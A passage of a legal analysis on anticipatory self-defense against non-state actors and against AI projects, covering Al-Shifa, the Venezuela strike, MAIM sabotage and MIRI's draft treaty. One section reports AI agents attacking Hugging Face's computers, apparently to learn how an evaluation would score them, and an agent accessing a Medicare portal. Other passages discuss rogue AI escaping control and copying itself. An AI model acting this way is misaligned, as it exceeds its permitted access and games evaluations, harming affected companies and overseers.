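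The International Court of Justice seemed to take the opposite view in its 2004 advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank. Israel had cited its right to defend itself against Palestinian attacks. In paragraph 139, the judges described Article 51 as recognizing self-defense against an "armed attack by one State against another State", and noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks to a foreign state. Lawyers defending Israel's position argued in *JUSTICE* that the passage is ambiguous. They have a point, since the judges did not write that *only* a state can commit an armed attack. Judge Higgins objected that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits self-defense to attacks by states.

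The Security Council had taken a different approach in Resolutions 1368 and 1373, adopted in September 2001 after the September 11 attacks. It affirmed the right of self-defense and condemned attacks by terrorists without identifying any state as the attacker. In its 2004 opinion, the court said Israel could not rely on these resolutions because the attacks on Israel came from territory that Israel itself controlled. That reasoning does not explain how the resolutions fit with the court's own description of Article 51.

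According to *Clearing Uncertainties of the Jurisprudence*, a German law journal article, the Council may have accepted self-defense against private attackers in the case of September 11, but two resolutions cannot by themselves prove a customary rule. In its letter of October 2001, the United States also blamed the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, for sheltering Al Qaeda. States that accepted the invasion may therefore have had the Taliban in mind as well as Al Qaeda.

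Later practice has moved toward the wider view. In 2007 the Institute of International Law, an association of leading scholars, resolved that Article 51 applies "as a matter of principle" to attacks by private groups. From 2014 the United States and several allies told the Council that they were bombing the Islamic State group in Syria in self-defense. Tsagourias argues in *Self-defence and non-state actors* (2025) that an armed attack is a factual event, so the right to respond should not depend on attributing the attack to a state. The court left the question open in its 2005 judgment on Uganda.

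An adviser can reasonably conclude that a private group can commit an armed attack, but should warn ministers that some governments disagree. This conclusion is harder to reach for an ordinary company, because the groups in these examples had fighters and had already killed people, while the chemical company only makes something that others would use. Arming rebels is not an armed attack even when a state does it, so A should identify the armed group as the attacker and the plant as part of its preparations.

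### When the host is "unwilling or unable"

Even if the group could commit an armed attack, B may have done nothing wrong. Some governments claim that a state may still use force on B's territory without B's consent if B will not or cannot stop the group. Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, traces this argument through South Africa's action in Zambia in 1980, Israel's attacks on Palestinian fighters in Lebanon in 1981, Turkey's operations in northern Iraq in 1996, and the 2011 American raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden.

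The United States, Australia, Canada and Turkey relied on the claim in letters about Syria. Germany and Belgium argued more narrowly that the Islamic State had taken territory out of the Syrian government's control. Syria objected. Brazil and Mexico reject self-defense against private groups unless a state is responsible for the attack, and China has said that states should obtain the host state's consent. When Colombia bombed a rebel camp in Ecuador in 2008, the Organization of American States said the bombing violated Ecuador's sovereignty.

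Supporters argue that a state should not have to endure attacks just because they come from a country with a weak government. This argument is persuasive when an armed group has seized a province and is firing rockets from it. But the state responding with force decides for itself whether the host has failed, and poor states are the most likely to fail the test. Terranova would drop the word "unable" for this reason, and also because she expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons that the poorest countries cannot stop. Her proposal would protect those countries, but a state under attack would have no right to strike back if the host tried in good faith to stop the attacks and failed.

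The claim is also narrower than governments sometimes suggest. As Völkerrechtsblog pointed out, it concerns where a state may use defensive force once it has a right of self-defense. It does not make other conduct an armed attack. If the chemical company were only selling illegal drugs, B's refusal to close it would not entitle A to bomb it.

State A's claim of self-defense is harder to sustain when the attack has not yet happened, because it depends on two disputed rules, one about acting early and the other about acting in a state that is not the attacker. A must also predict what both the group and the host state, B, will do. If A is 80 percent sure that the group will attack and 70 percent sure that B will not stop it, and the two judgments are independent, the chance that both are right is only 56 percent.

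The timing of the attack can also weaken A's claim that B is unable to stop it. If the attack is months away, B has time to send in the police, so it is difficult to call B unable. If the attack is hours away, B may have no time to act, but then A has to explain why it did not ask for help as soon as it learned of the plot. A might fear that someone in B's government would warn the group, which is a good reason not to ask if A has evidence of such contacts, but not if it simply distrusts B.

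The host state can usually stop a company more easily than a militia. A company has an address, a bank account and suppliers, and the police can arrest its managers. A government that cannot defeat rebels may still be able to close a factory.

### The killing of a gang leader in Venezuela

The United States came close to using the "unwilling or unable" argument in Latin America. In September 2025 it began attacking boats it accused of smuggling drugs, and President Trump told Congress that some states in the region had shown an "inability or unwillingness" to deal with the threat. One target was Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang the United States had designated a terrorist organization. UN human rights experts replied that there was "no evidence" that the gang was committing an armed attack on the United States, according to IDPC (2025), a network of drug policy groups.

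Schmitt agreed that drug trafficking is not an armed attack, because other people have to distribute and sell the drugs, and users have to buy them, before anyone comes to harm. He thought this would be true even if a cartel meant to hurt Americans. He accepts the "unwilling or unable" claim in general, but thought it could not justify strikes in Venezuela.

In June 2026 an American strike in Venezuela killed Héctor Guerrero Flores, the leader of the Tren de Aragua gang. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the strike hit a gang compound and showed a "shared U.S. and Venezuelan commitment" to fighting such groups, according to Texas Public Radio's *Trump says U.S. military strike killed leader of Tren de Aragua gang* (2026). TAG24's *Trump says "swift and lethal" US strike has killed leader* reports that Venezuela's communications ministry described a joint operation in Bolívar state, with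 shared intelligence and "specialized technological support". Both governments' statements suggest that Venezuela consented, so the strike does not support a right to act without consent.

There is some doubt about the consent, because American forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro in January and the interim government of Delcy Rodríguez may have felt unable to refuse. A state cannot rely on consent that it obtained by threatening force. But the two countries had restored diplomatic relations in March, and nobody has produced evidence of a threat over this operation. UPI's *Considerations for U.S. strikes against terrorists in Latin America* used the cautious phrase "at least nominal host-government concurrence".

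Valid consent would mean that the strike did not violate Venezuela's sovereignty, but it would not by itself make the killing lawful. Venezuela can permit only what it could lawfully do itself. Outside an armed conflict, police may deliberately kill someone only if this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The Venezuelan ministry mentioned clashes with gang members, which might help justify some use of force. However, Trump wrote that American forces had acted "to successfully execute" Guerrero, which suggests that they were not trying to arrest him. Bridgeman, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Key Questions on U.S. Killing Tren de Aragua Leader Inside Venezuela*, asked whether the strike amounted to murder or an extrajudicial killing.

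### The strike on the Al-Shifa factory

The American attack on a Sudanese medicine factory in 1998 is the closest precedent for striking a company. On August 7, Al Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. On August 20, the United States fired missiles at training camps in Afghanistan and at the Al-Shifa factory near Khartoum. President Bill Clinton said the factory had links to bin Laden's network and was producing an ingredient for nerve gas.

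The main physical evidence was a soil sample that the CIA had secretly obtained from near the factory. Officials said it contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Monday, August 24, 1998* records that they also claimed senior Iraqi scientists were helping to make parts of the agent there. The evidence about bin Laden was vaguer. The defense secretary said that bin Laden had "some financial interest" in the plant, while an intelligence official said only that he had given money to Sudan's military industry and that the plant was believed to be part of it.

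The United States sent its Article 51 letter on the day of the strikes (*Letter dated 20 August 1998 from the Permanent Representative*, 1998). It reported that it was responding to "a series of armed attacks" on its embassies and citizens, and cited "convincing information from a variety of reliable sources" that bin Laden's organization was responsible for the bombings. It added that more attacks were in preparation and that it had repeatedly urged Sudan and the Taliban to stop working with the organization. The White House (1998) likewise told Congress that the strikes responded to an "imminent threat" of further attacks.

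The embassy bombings gave the United States a serious claim against Al Qaeda, but a weak reason to destroy the Al-Shifa factory. The bombers had used ordinary explosives, and nobody showed that the factory had supplied them. The legal case for destroying it therefore depended on the threat of a future chemical attack. Even an accurate soil test would not have shown that Al Qaeda had a usable chemical weapon or had decided to use one.

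Sudan sent the Security Council four documents disputing the claim about chemical weapons and asked for a UN mission to inspect the site. The Arab League condemned the attack on Sudan. The Council discussed the strikes in private on August 24 but took no action, and the mission never went. The refusal to hold an inspection makes the American account harder to accept, because an inspection might have supported it.

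Clinton and his senior advisers continued to defend the decision. But the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment of the factory. The assessment could still be correct, but the public evidence does not prove the United States' case.

The factory's owner, the businessman Salah Idris, spent more than a decade seeking redress. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out his allegations in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010). He alleged that the factory had been Sudan's largest maker of medicines and had produced over half of those the country used. He also alleged that the United States did not know who owned the factory when it attacked, learned his name within three days, and then began telling reporters that he had ties to bin Laden. The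 judges assumed these allegations were true, as courts do at that stage of a case.

Idris first asked the Court of Federal Claims for $50 million, arguing that the government had taken his property. The court dismissed the claim in 2003 because the Constitution does not entitle an "enemy target of military force" to compensation. An appeals court upheld the dismissal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A compensation bill in Congress never made it out of committee.

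A separate suit alleged negligence, trespass, defamation and a breach of international law. After a lower court dismissed it, Idris dropped his demand for money and asked only for a retraction and declarations in his favor. In 2010 all nine appeals court judges ruled against him, although four agreed only with the result. The majority held that "the foreign target of a military strike cannot challenge in court the wisdom" of the American response, as quoted in the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America*. It left such decisions to the president and Congress, and did not decide whether the evidence against the factory was sound.

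A company in this position has few alternatives. Only states can sue in the International Court of Justice. Sudan could have taken up the company's claim, but the United States had withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. A government that bombs the wrong factory may therefore never have to defend its evidence before a judge, so its legal adviser has more reason to examine that evidence before the strike.

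### Asking the host to act

The ordinary way to deal with a dangerous company is to ask its government to stop it. State A can ask state B to inspect the company's plant, freeze its accounts and arrest its managers. If B lacks the skill or equipment, A can offer to send experts or take part in a joint operation. B decides what A's people may do, so A should get the terms in writing from an official with authority to grant them.

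B has its own reason to respond, because a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. The International Court of Justice stated it in its 1949 judgment in the *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946 and 44 sailors died. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

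The duty requires reasonable effort, not success. In the 2005 case about Uganda, the court did not accept that the Congo's failure to act against rebels in remote mountains was enough to show that it had tolerated them. Terranova lists signs that a host is making an effort, such as investigating attacks, prosecuting or extraditing suspects, and complying with Security Council resolutions. Governments disagree about how far the duty binds them in cyberspace.

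Since B has to know about the danger, A should name the company, describe the suspected plot and share enough intelligence for B's police to act on. If B then does nothing, it may be in breach and A could consider countermeasures, but B's failure is not itself an armed attack. In *Corfu Channel*, the court also condemned Britain for later sweeping the strait for mines without Albania's permission. Britain said that it was collecting evidence, and it was right about the mines, but it was not entitled to enforce the law itself.

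### What private defenders may do

A company that expects to be attacked has no right of self-defense under international law, because Article 51 gives that right to states. A bank that discovers a plan to destroy its records has to rely on domestic law, as do security firms and volunteers who want to "hack back" by breaking into an attacker's computers.

Hacking back against an intruder is a crime in most countries. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorized access to computers and makes no exception for a victim who retaliates. Bills introduced in Congress in 2017 and 2019 would have allowed some hacking back, but neither passed. A company can still block an intruder, repair its network, keep records for the police and ask a court to order the seizure of the internet addresses the attacker is using.

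Permission from its own state would not fully protect a company that hacks computers abroad. Suppose A's law lets the bank hack back, and the bank traces the intruder to a server in state C. The server belongs to a hospital that the intruder has also hacked, and the bank shuts it down. C could prosecute the bank's staff under its own law. A would not be responsible for the bank's act just because A's law allowed companies to defend themselves. But A might have breached its duty of due diligence if it knew of the danger to C and did nothing. If A's officials had told the bank to shut down the server, C could treat the act as A's own.

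## Acting against AI projects and AI systems

Several writers on AI risk want governments to be ready to sabotage or bomb the data centers where developers train AI systems. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, would let one country dominate all the others, or would escape human control and kill everyone. Either outcome could be worse than any armed attack in history, but an adviser considering anticipatory self-defense still has to ask who is about to carry out an armed attack, and against whom.

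### Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known proposal in a 2023 article for *TIME*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. He called for governments to agree to shut down every large cluster of AI chips and cap the computing power used to train any AI system. If a country outside the agreement built such a cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a war less than a breach of these limits.

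Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his advice might cause. Yudkowsky told his critics that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He did mean that governments should be willing to bomb a data center in another country even if that country had nuclear weapons.

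He did not offer a legal justification, and it is hard to construct one. The country would not be a party to the moratorium, so building the cluster would not break any promise. The bombers would also arrive before the country had trained a dangerous system, let alone decided to attack anyone with it. The closest precedent is Israel's strike on Osirak, which the Security Council unanimously condemned.

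### A ladder of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expected governments to sabotage one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They predicted a standoff, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which no power would dare to bid for superintelligence because its rivals would disable the project before it was finished.

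Hendrycks and colleagues arranged the possible measures on a ladder that starts with spying and ends with war. They thought physical attacks on data centers would probably be unnecessary, and wanted governments to make the ladder clear to one another so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of something larger. Different legal rules apply to each step:

| Step | Examples | Likely legal position |
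|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, hacking their phones | Not a use of force, though it may violate sovereignty |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a trained model, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Usually below the level of force, but still needs a justification |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centers or power plants | Probably force if it causes serious physical damage |
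| Physical attack | Bombing data centers or power plants | Force, so it needs self-defense or the Security Council's authorization |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening unrelated targets | Force, and very hard to defend as necessary and proportionate |

The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, an analysis of possible cyber sabotage against China's AI, similarly argued that most such operations would not amount to force. A government would therefore not need to justify them as self-defense against an imminent attack, but it would still have to follow the other rules on interfering with foreign states.

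If state A secretly corrupts the data that state B uses to train a model, A will probably want to call this a countermeasure. A countermeasure is lawful only in response to a prior breach, and no general rule of international law forbids B to train a powerful model, so A would have to find some other obligation that B had broken.

The standoff also depends on threats, and Article 2(4) bans threats as well as attacks. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be illegal, so is the threat to carry it out. A government may therefore break the rule just by announcing that it will bomb any foreign project above a certain size. It could lawfully warn that it will defend itself if a rival prepares an attack, but that warning would deter much less AI development than Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind.

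### The claim that this is self-defense

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, criticized the threat of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that this criticism "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argued that the aggressor is the state that pursues total dominance through superintelligence, that this pursuit could count as an "act of war", and that sabotage would only preserve the balance of power.

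Their argument has some force as strategy. A country that alone possessed superintelligence might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons, and no rival would trust its promise not to do so. But Article 51 of the Charter requires an armed attack, not an "act of war", and a state does not commit an armed attack by becoming stronger than its neighbors, even if they can never catch up. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, which frightened the Soviet Union but did not give it a right to bomb American laboratories.

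Hendrycks and Khoja also wrote that states would disrupt projects whenever they perceived them as imminent threats. Governments may well behave this way, but the judges in the Oil Platforms case held that necessity is objective, so perceiving a threat is not enough. The original paper was more legally accurate when it called the sabotage "preventive".

Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expected norms to change as officials understood the danger. Customary law could change too, though secret sabotage would do little to change it, as with Israel's 2007 strike on Syria, which Israel did not acknowledge for years. Hendrycks and Khoja saw an advantage in sabotage that could deter a rival without anyone identifying the saboteur. That anonymity is hard to reconcile with an Article 51 letter, in which a state reports to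 the Security Council that it has acted in self-defense.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes the claim that rivals will sabotage each other's projects from the claim that governments should try to make this standoff stable. Neither claim is about law, and governments can be right to expect sabotage without having a legal defense for it.

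### Whether sabotage would work

Most critics of MAIM have questioned whether it would work, not whether it would be lawful. Their objections still matter to an adviser, because force is necessary only if it can stop the attack, and a state needs evidence that the attack is coming.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argued that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to a saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. The essay also described exercises in which players representing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects without halting them. If each strike delays a project by only a few months, the attacking government will soon want to strike again, and a defense that it has to repeat indefinitely is hard to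 keep proportionate.

The critics also doubted that governments would know when to act. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger, because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed an "intelligence recursion" as the trigger for AI, in which AI systems carry out AI research by themselves and each generation designs the next. MIRI objected that developers are approaching this gradually, so no single step would clearly cross the line. A foreign government would have to detect it from outside, when even the developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do.

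The speed of the recursion is also in dispute. David Abecassis of MIRI thought it might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals too little time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections put it at months to years. A longer timeline makes their plan more practical but weakens the case for early force, since a government with months to spare can still negotiate, demand inspections or impose sanctions.

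MIRI's solution was to set an earlier trigger, the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, because foreign governments can see factories and large buildings. A government can be more certain that a rival is building a data center than that it is automating research, but the legal case for acting is weaker because building a data center is further removed from any attack.

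### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI followed this approach in its November 2025 draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Developers would need approval for training runs above 10^22 arithmetic operations, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. Members would also have to declare any computing cluster more powerful than 16 H100 AI chips and open it to inspectors.

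Article XII of the draft treaty would allow "Protective Actions" against violations. It cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defense "may require pre-emptive actions" because superintelligence would be a large and fast-moving threat. A member could hack a project, seize its chips or bomb its hardware, whether or not the target state had joined the treaty.

The draft sets sensible limits on force, which must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, a member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. It must also publish a statement that identifies its targets and explains what would make it stop, which is more precise than most governments have been about their own first strikes.

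But Article XII changes what has to be imminent. A member could act on "credible evidence" that someone is carrying out, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty. The draft would require a government to show only that such research is under way or imminent, while Webster's formula and even the last-window test require it to show that an attack is coming.

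Other definitions widen the gap. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that *could* plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, even if nobody intends to use it that way. It also presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Members can agree to apply that presumption to each other, but it would not help a member prove an armed attack by a country that had never joined.

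Members would also promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression. The promise might count as consent to strikes on their own data centers, though the usual doubts about advance consent apply, and it cannot bind non-members. The coalition's Executive Council would review each action afterward. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and decide by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself, as it can in the Security Council.

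Scher and colleagues listed Stuxnet, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents. They explained that a precedent shows that governments can do something, but not that it will work. The examples also do not show that such actions are lawful.

Legal scholars have written little that would settle the matter. *The Role of AI in Determining Necessity and Proportionality* (*International Law Studies*, 2026) notes that research on military AI has mostly concerned the conduct of war, and that little of it has addressed decisions to start one. The paper discusses AI as a tool for making those decisions, not as a target. In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, Grimal and Pollard (2022) argued for force against grave threats that are not imminent, but they wanted AI systems to authorize it. They called their position "highly provocative".

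### When a state builds the system

Suppose state B's defense ministry is training a system that it expects to be superintelligent. B has no plan to attack anyone, but its rival A fears that B will be able to do whatever it likes once the system works. A wants to bomb the data center now.

B is acquiring a means of attack, which the law treats differently from an attack, and A has no evidence that B has decided to order one. A could reply that superintelligence leaves no time between having the weapon and using it, because the system might disable A's defenses within minutes of B's order. That speed is a good reason to worry about an order, but missiles that arrive in minutes have posed the same problem since the 1950s.

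If B had instead finished the system and ordered it to shut down A's power grid and air traffic control at dawn, the data center would have the same role as a missile launcher. A could then claim anticipatory self-defense on the same terms as in the missile example, even though the weapon is new.

In a harder case between these two, B's president has signed an order to use the system against A as soon as training ends in three days, after which A will be unable to stop it. A can show that B is committed to attacking and that A will soon lose its chance to prevent it, which is more than Israel could show over Osirak. A probably cannot show that the system will work. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before developers have trained it. If the outcome is that uncertain, B resembles the state whose missiles have failed every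 test, not the one that only has to load the fuel. Earlier versions of the same system, or successful tests during training, could make A's case much stronger.

A may also fear that B will lose control of the system. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this the likely result of an unrestrained intelligence recursion. In that case, B would not intend to attack A and would suffer from the disaster along with everyone else. The International Court of Justice has given some weight to intention. In the Oil Platforms case, it noted that whoever fired the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City* could not have aimed it at that ship. Many lawyers criticized this reasoning, since a state that fires missiles into a busy harbor is attacking someone. An accident is further from an armed attack than such missile fire is. In 1986, the Chernobyl nuclear reactor spread radioactive material across much of Europe,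 and no government claimed that the Soviet Union had attacked its country.

The law on force therefore provides no good remedy against a state that recklessly endangers the world. A threatened state could plead necessity for some lesser breach, but not for a bombing. *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum* (Lubin, 2025) argued that international law covers too little of what states do in peacetime to prepare for war, including the choices they build into military AI. Lubin may be right, and an agreement on inspections would fill part of the gap. But the lack of a rule against dangerous research does not give other states a right to stop it by bombing.

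### When a company builds the system

Private companies run most of the leading AI projects, so the more realistic case is a company in B that is training a powerful system to sell. Neither the company nor B wants to attack A, so A's lawyers could not identify an attacker.

Under the rules of attribution, subsidies and praise from B's government would not make the training run an act of B. MIRI suggested that fear of falling behind might lead governments to let companies press ahead. Such a decision not to regulate would fall short of an order to attack. A would have a better case if B's army had taken over the project and given the company its instructions, but A would still need evidence of a planned attack.

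The company may also operate in several countries. Scher and colleagues gave the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who controls chips in a third. If A bombs the chips, it uses force on the territory of the third country, which may have done nothing except allow someone to build a data center.

That country is also best able to stop the training, since it could at least cut off the building's electricity. A could also ask chipmakers' governments to block further sales to the company. A would struggle to explain why it needed to bomb the building unless these governments refused to act and the company was preparing a real attack.

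Under MIRI's treaty, members would have to stop companies in their territory from breaking the limits. A member that failed to do so would be in breach, and other members could respond with countermeasures. This is probably the most useful legal effect such a treaty could have, and it doesn't depend on stretching the meaning of Article 51.

### When a system acts outside its operator's control

An AI system may also do something its operator did not intend. Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A week later, OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how an evaluation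 would score them.

The incident was alarming but fell far short of an armed attack. Public accounts describe a break-in and mention no deaths or destruction on the scale of a bombing. Both companies are based in the United States, so there was no obvious foreign attacker or foreign victim. Nobody has suggested that the US government ordered it. The legal questions were about computer crime, negligence and regulation.

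An AI agent's reported access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 was even further from the threshold. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, holds sensitive records, but even a government that deliberately copied them would only be spying.

Suppose the harm was much worse, and a company's agents in B shut down hospitals across A, killing dozens of patients. The effects might be grave enough for an armed attack, but no government intended them, and a machine cannot be a party to the UN Charter. The law applies to the people and institutions behind the machine. If the agents belonged to B's army, B could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), states have affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

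For a company's agents, the question is what B did or failed to do. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (2026) examines intention and causation, the obvious points of dispute when nobody chose the harmful act. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) separates two questions about causation: whether the harm would have happened without the state's conduct and, if not, whether it was direct and foreseeable enough to hold the state responsible.

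Foreseeability will probably become easier to prove. Before July 2026, a government might have argued that nobody expected a company's agents to join an attack like the one on Hugging Face. A government that has read the reports on that incident and still does nothing about similar agents in its territory will find this harder to argue. It may then have breached its duty of due diligence toward the victim, and that breach could justify countermeasures but not force.

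Lawyers who accept self-defense against private groups might extend it to the agents. Even then, bombing the data center is unlikely to be necessary, because the company can switch off the agents before A's aircraft arrive. If the agents have copied themselves to servers in several countries, as Hendrycks and colleagues feared a rogue AI might, bombing one building will not stop them. A would do better to ask each host to disconnect its servers and, if nobody answers, to rely on the plea of necessity for a limited intrusion.

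### Whether a fast training run makes an attack imminent

The best argument for acting early is that a training run can finish before diplomacy has time to work. The notes to MIRI's draft treaty estimate that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring begins. The ban begins at 10^24, or 100 times as many. A data center with 100,000 H100s has 6,250 times as many chips, so at the same speed per chip it would reach the banned level in about 2.8 hours (7.3 days × 100 ÷ 6,250). It would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because so many chips rarely work together as efficiently as 16.

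The draft's procedure for resolving suspicions is much slower. A member that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to provide clarification. The data center could perform the banned number of operations 12 times in 36 hours and more than 40 times in five days, so a government that waited for clarification might receive it only after the training had finished.

These figures show that a training run may be imminent, but not that an attack is, and the draft's notes suggest that such a run is still far from an attack. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10^24 operations because they expected models below that level to be safe with current methods and wanted a margin in case methods improved. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about three times as many operations. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit.

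None of those models was a superintelligence or the start of an armed attack. If governments had treated crossing the threshold as proof of an imminent attack, they would have bombed dozens of data centers without preventing any attack. The threshold works as an early warning that gives governments a reason to ask questions and send inspectors. It is valuable because it comes long before the danger, so a government cannot also claim that crossing it proves there is no time left.

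Speed still matters if A has separate evidence that B has decided to attack and only needs to finish a model, because a training run of 2.8 hours leaves no time for the Security Council to act. But the period for trying peaceful means starts before the training does. Scher and colleagues thought that data centers with more than 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, and that governments could locate large ones within days or weeks. Such data centers also take a long time to build. If A has watched B build one for two years and objects only on the day B switches it on, A has caused much of the emergency itself.

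### What a strike on a data center would hit

A legal adviser also has to consider what other services a targeted data center hosts. Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services data centers on March 1, 2026, according to *Has Iran Exposed Everything?*, published by TRENDS, a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. Iran was attacking Gulf states during a war, not trying to stop a training run, but the strikes show how hitting a data center can affect the businesses that rely on it. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) reports that some banks in the Emirates had outages and that Amazon advised customers to move their operations elsewhere. In 2021 an accidental fire at a data center in Strasbourg took more than 3.6 million web pages offline.

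Even if A were acting in lawful self-defense, the law of war would allow it to attack only military objectives. A data center that trains a weapon for B's army would be a much clearer target than one that trains a commercial model and also stores hospital records. Lawyers disagree on whether data itself can be a military objective. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises this question about centers with both military and civilian customers. The engineers inside a data center are normally civilians, and A may not target them unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting.

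Hendrycks and colleagues recommended building large AI data centers far from cities so that a strike on them would endanger fewer people. Scher and colleagues thought that a strike could probably shut down a data center without much harm to its surroundings, even near a city. Both groups may underestimate the harm to distant users who depend on the data center. A strike might also fail to destroy the dangerous system, because developers can keep a copy of a trained model elsewhere. Striking makes more sense before training ends, but the evidence of a coming attack is usually weakest then.

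### Whether governments have a duty to control AI

Some writers argue that governments have a duty to protect people from dangerous AI, and this duty might seem to support a right to stop foreign projects. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) bases the duty on the ban on genocide and on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty. It suggests that a state could sometimes be responsible for failing to protect people from being killed by AI.

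The argument from the right to life reasonably supports regulating AI companies at home, because the Covenant requires a government to protect the lives of people within its territory and jurisdiction. The treaty does not require the government to bomb companies elsewhere. A state that fails to regulate its AI companies may violate its own people's rights without attacking people in other states.

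An accident would be hard to classify as genocide, because the crime requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Even where genocide is a real danger, the duty to prevent it does not override the ban on force. In a 2007 case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a state trying to prevent genocide must act within the limits of international law.

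State A can still use these duties in diplomacy. It can ask B to inspect a project, explain its safety measures or pause a training run, and argue that B owes this to its own citizens as well as its neighbors. B's diplomats will probably ask what A has required of its own AI companies, so A's lawyers should have an answer ready.
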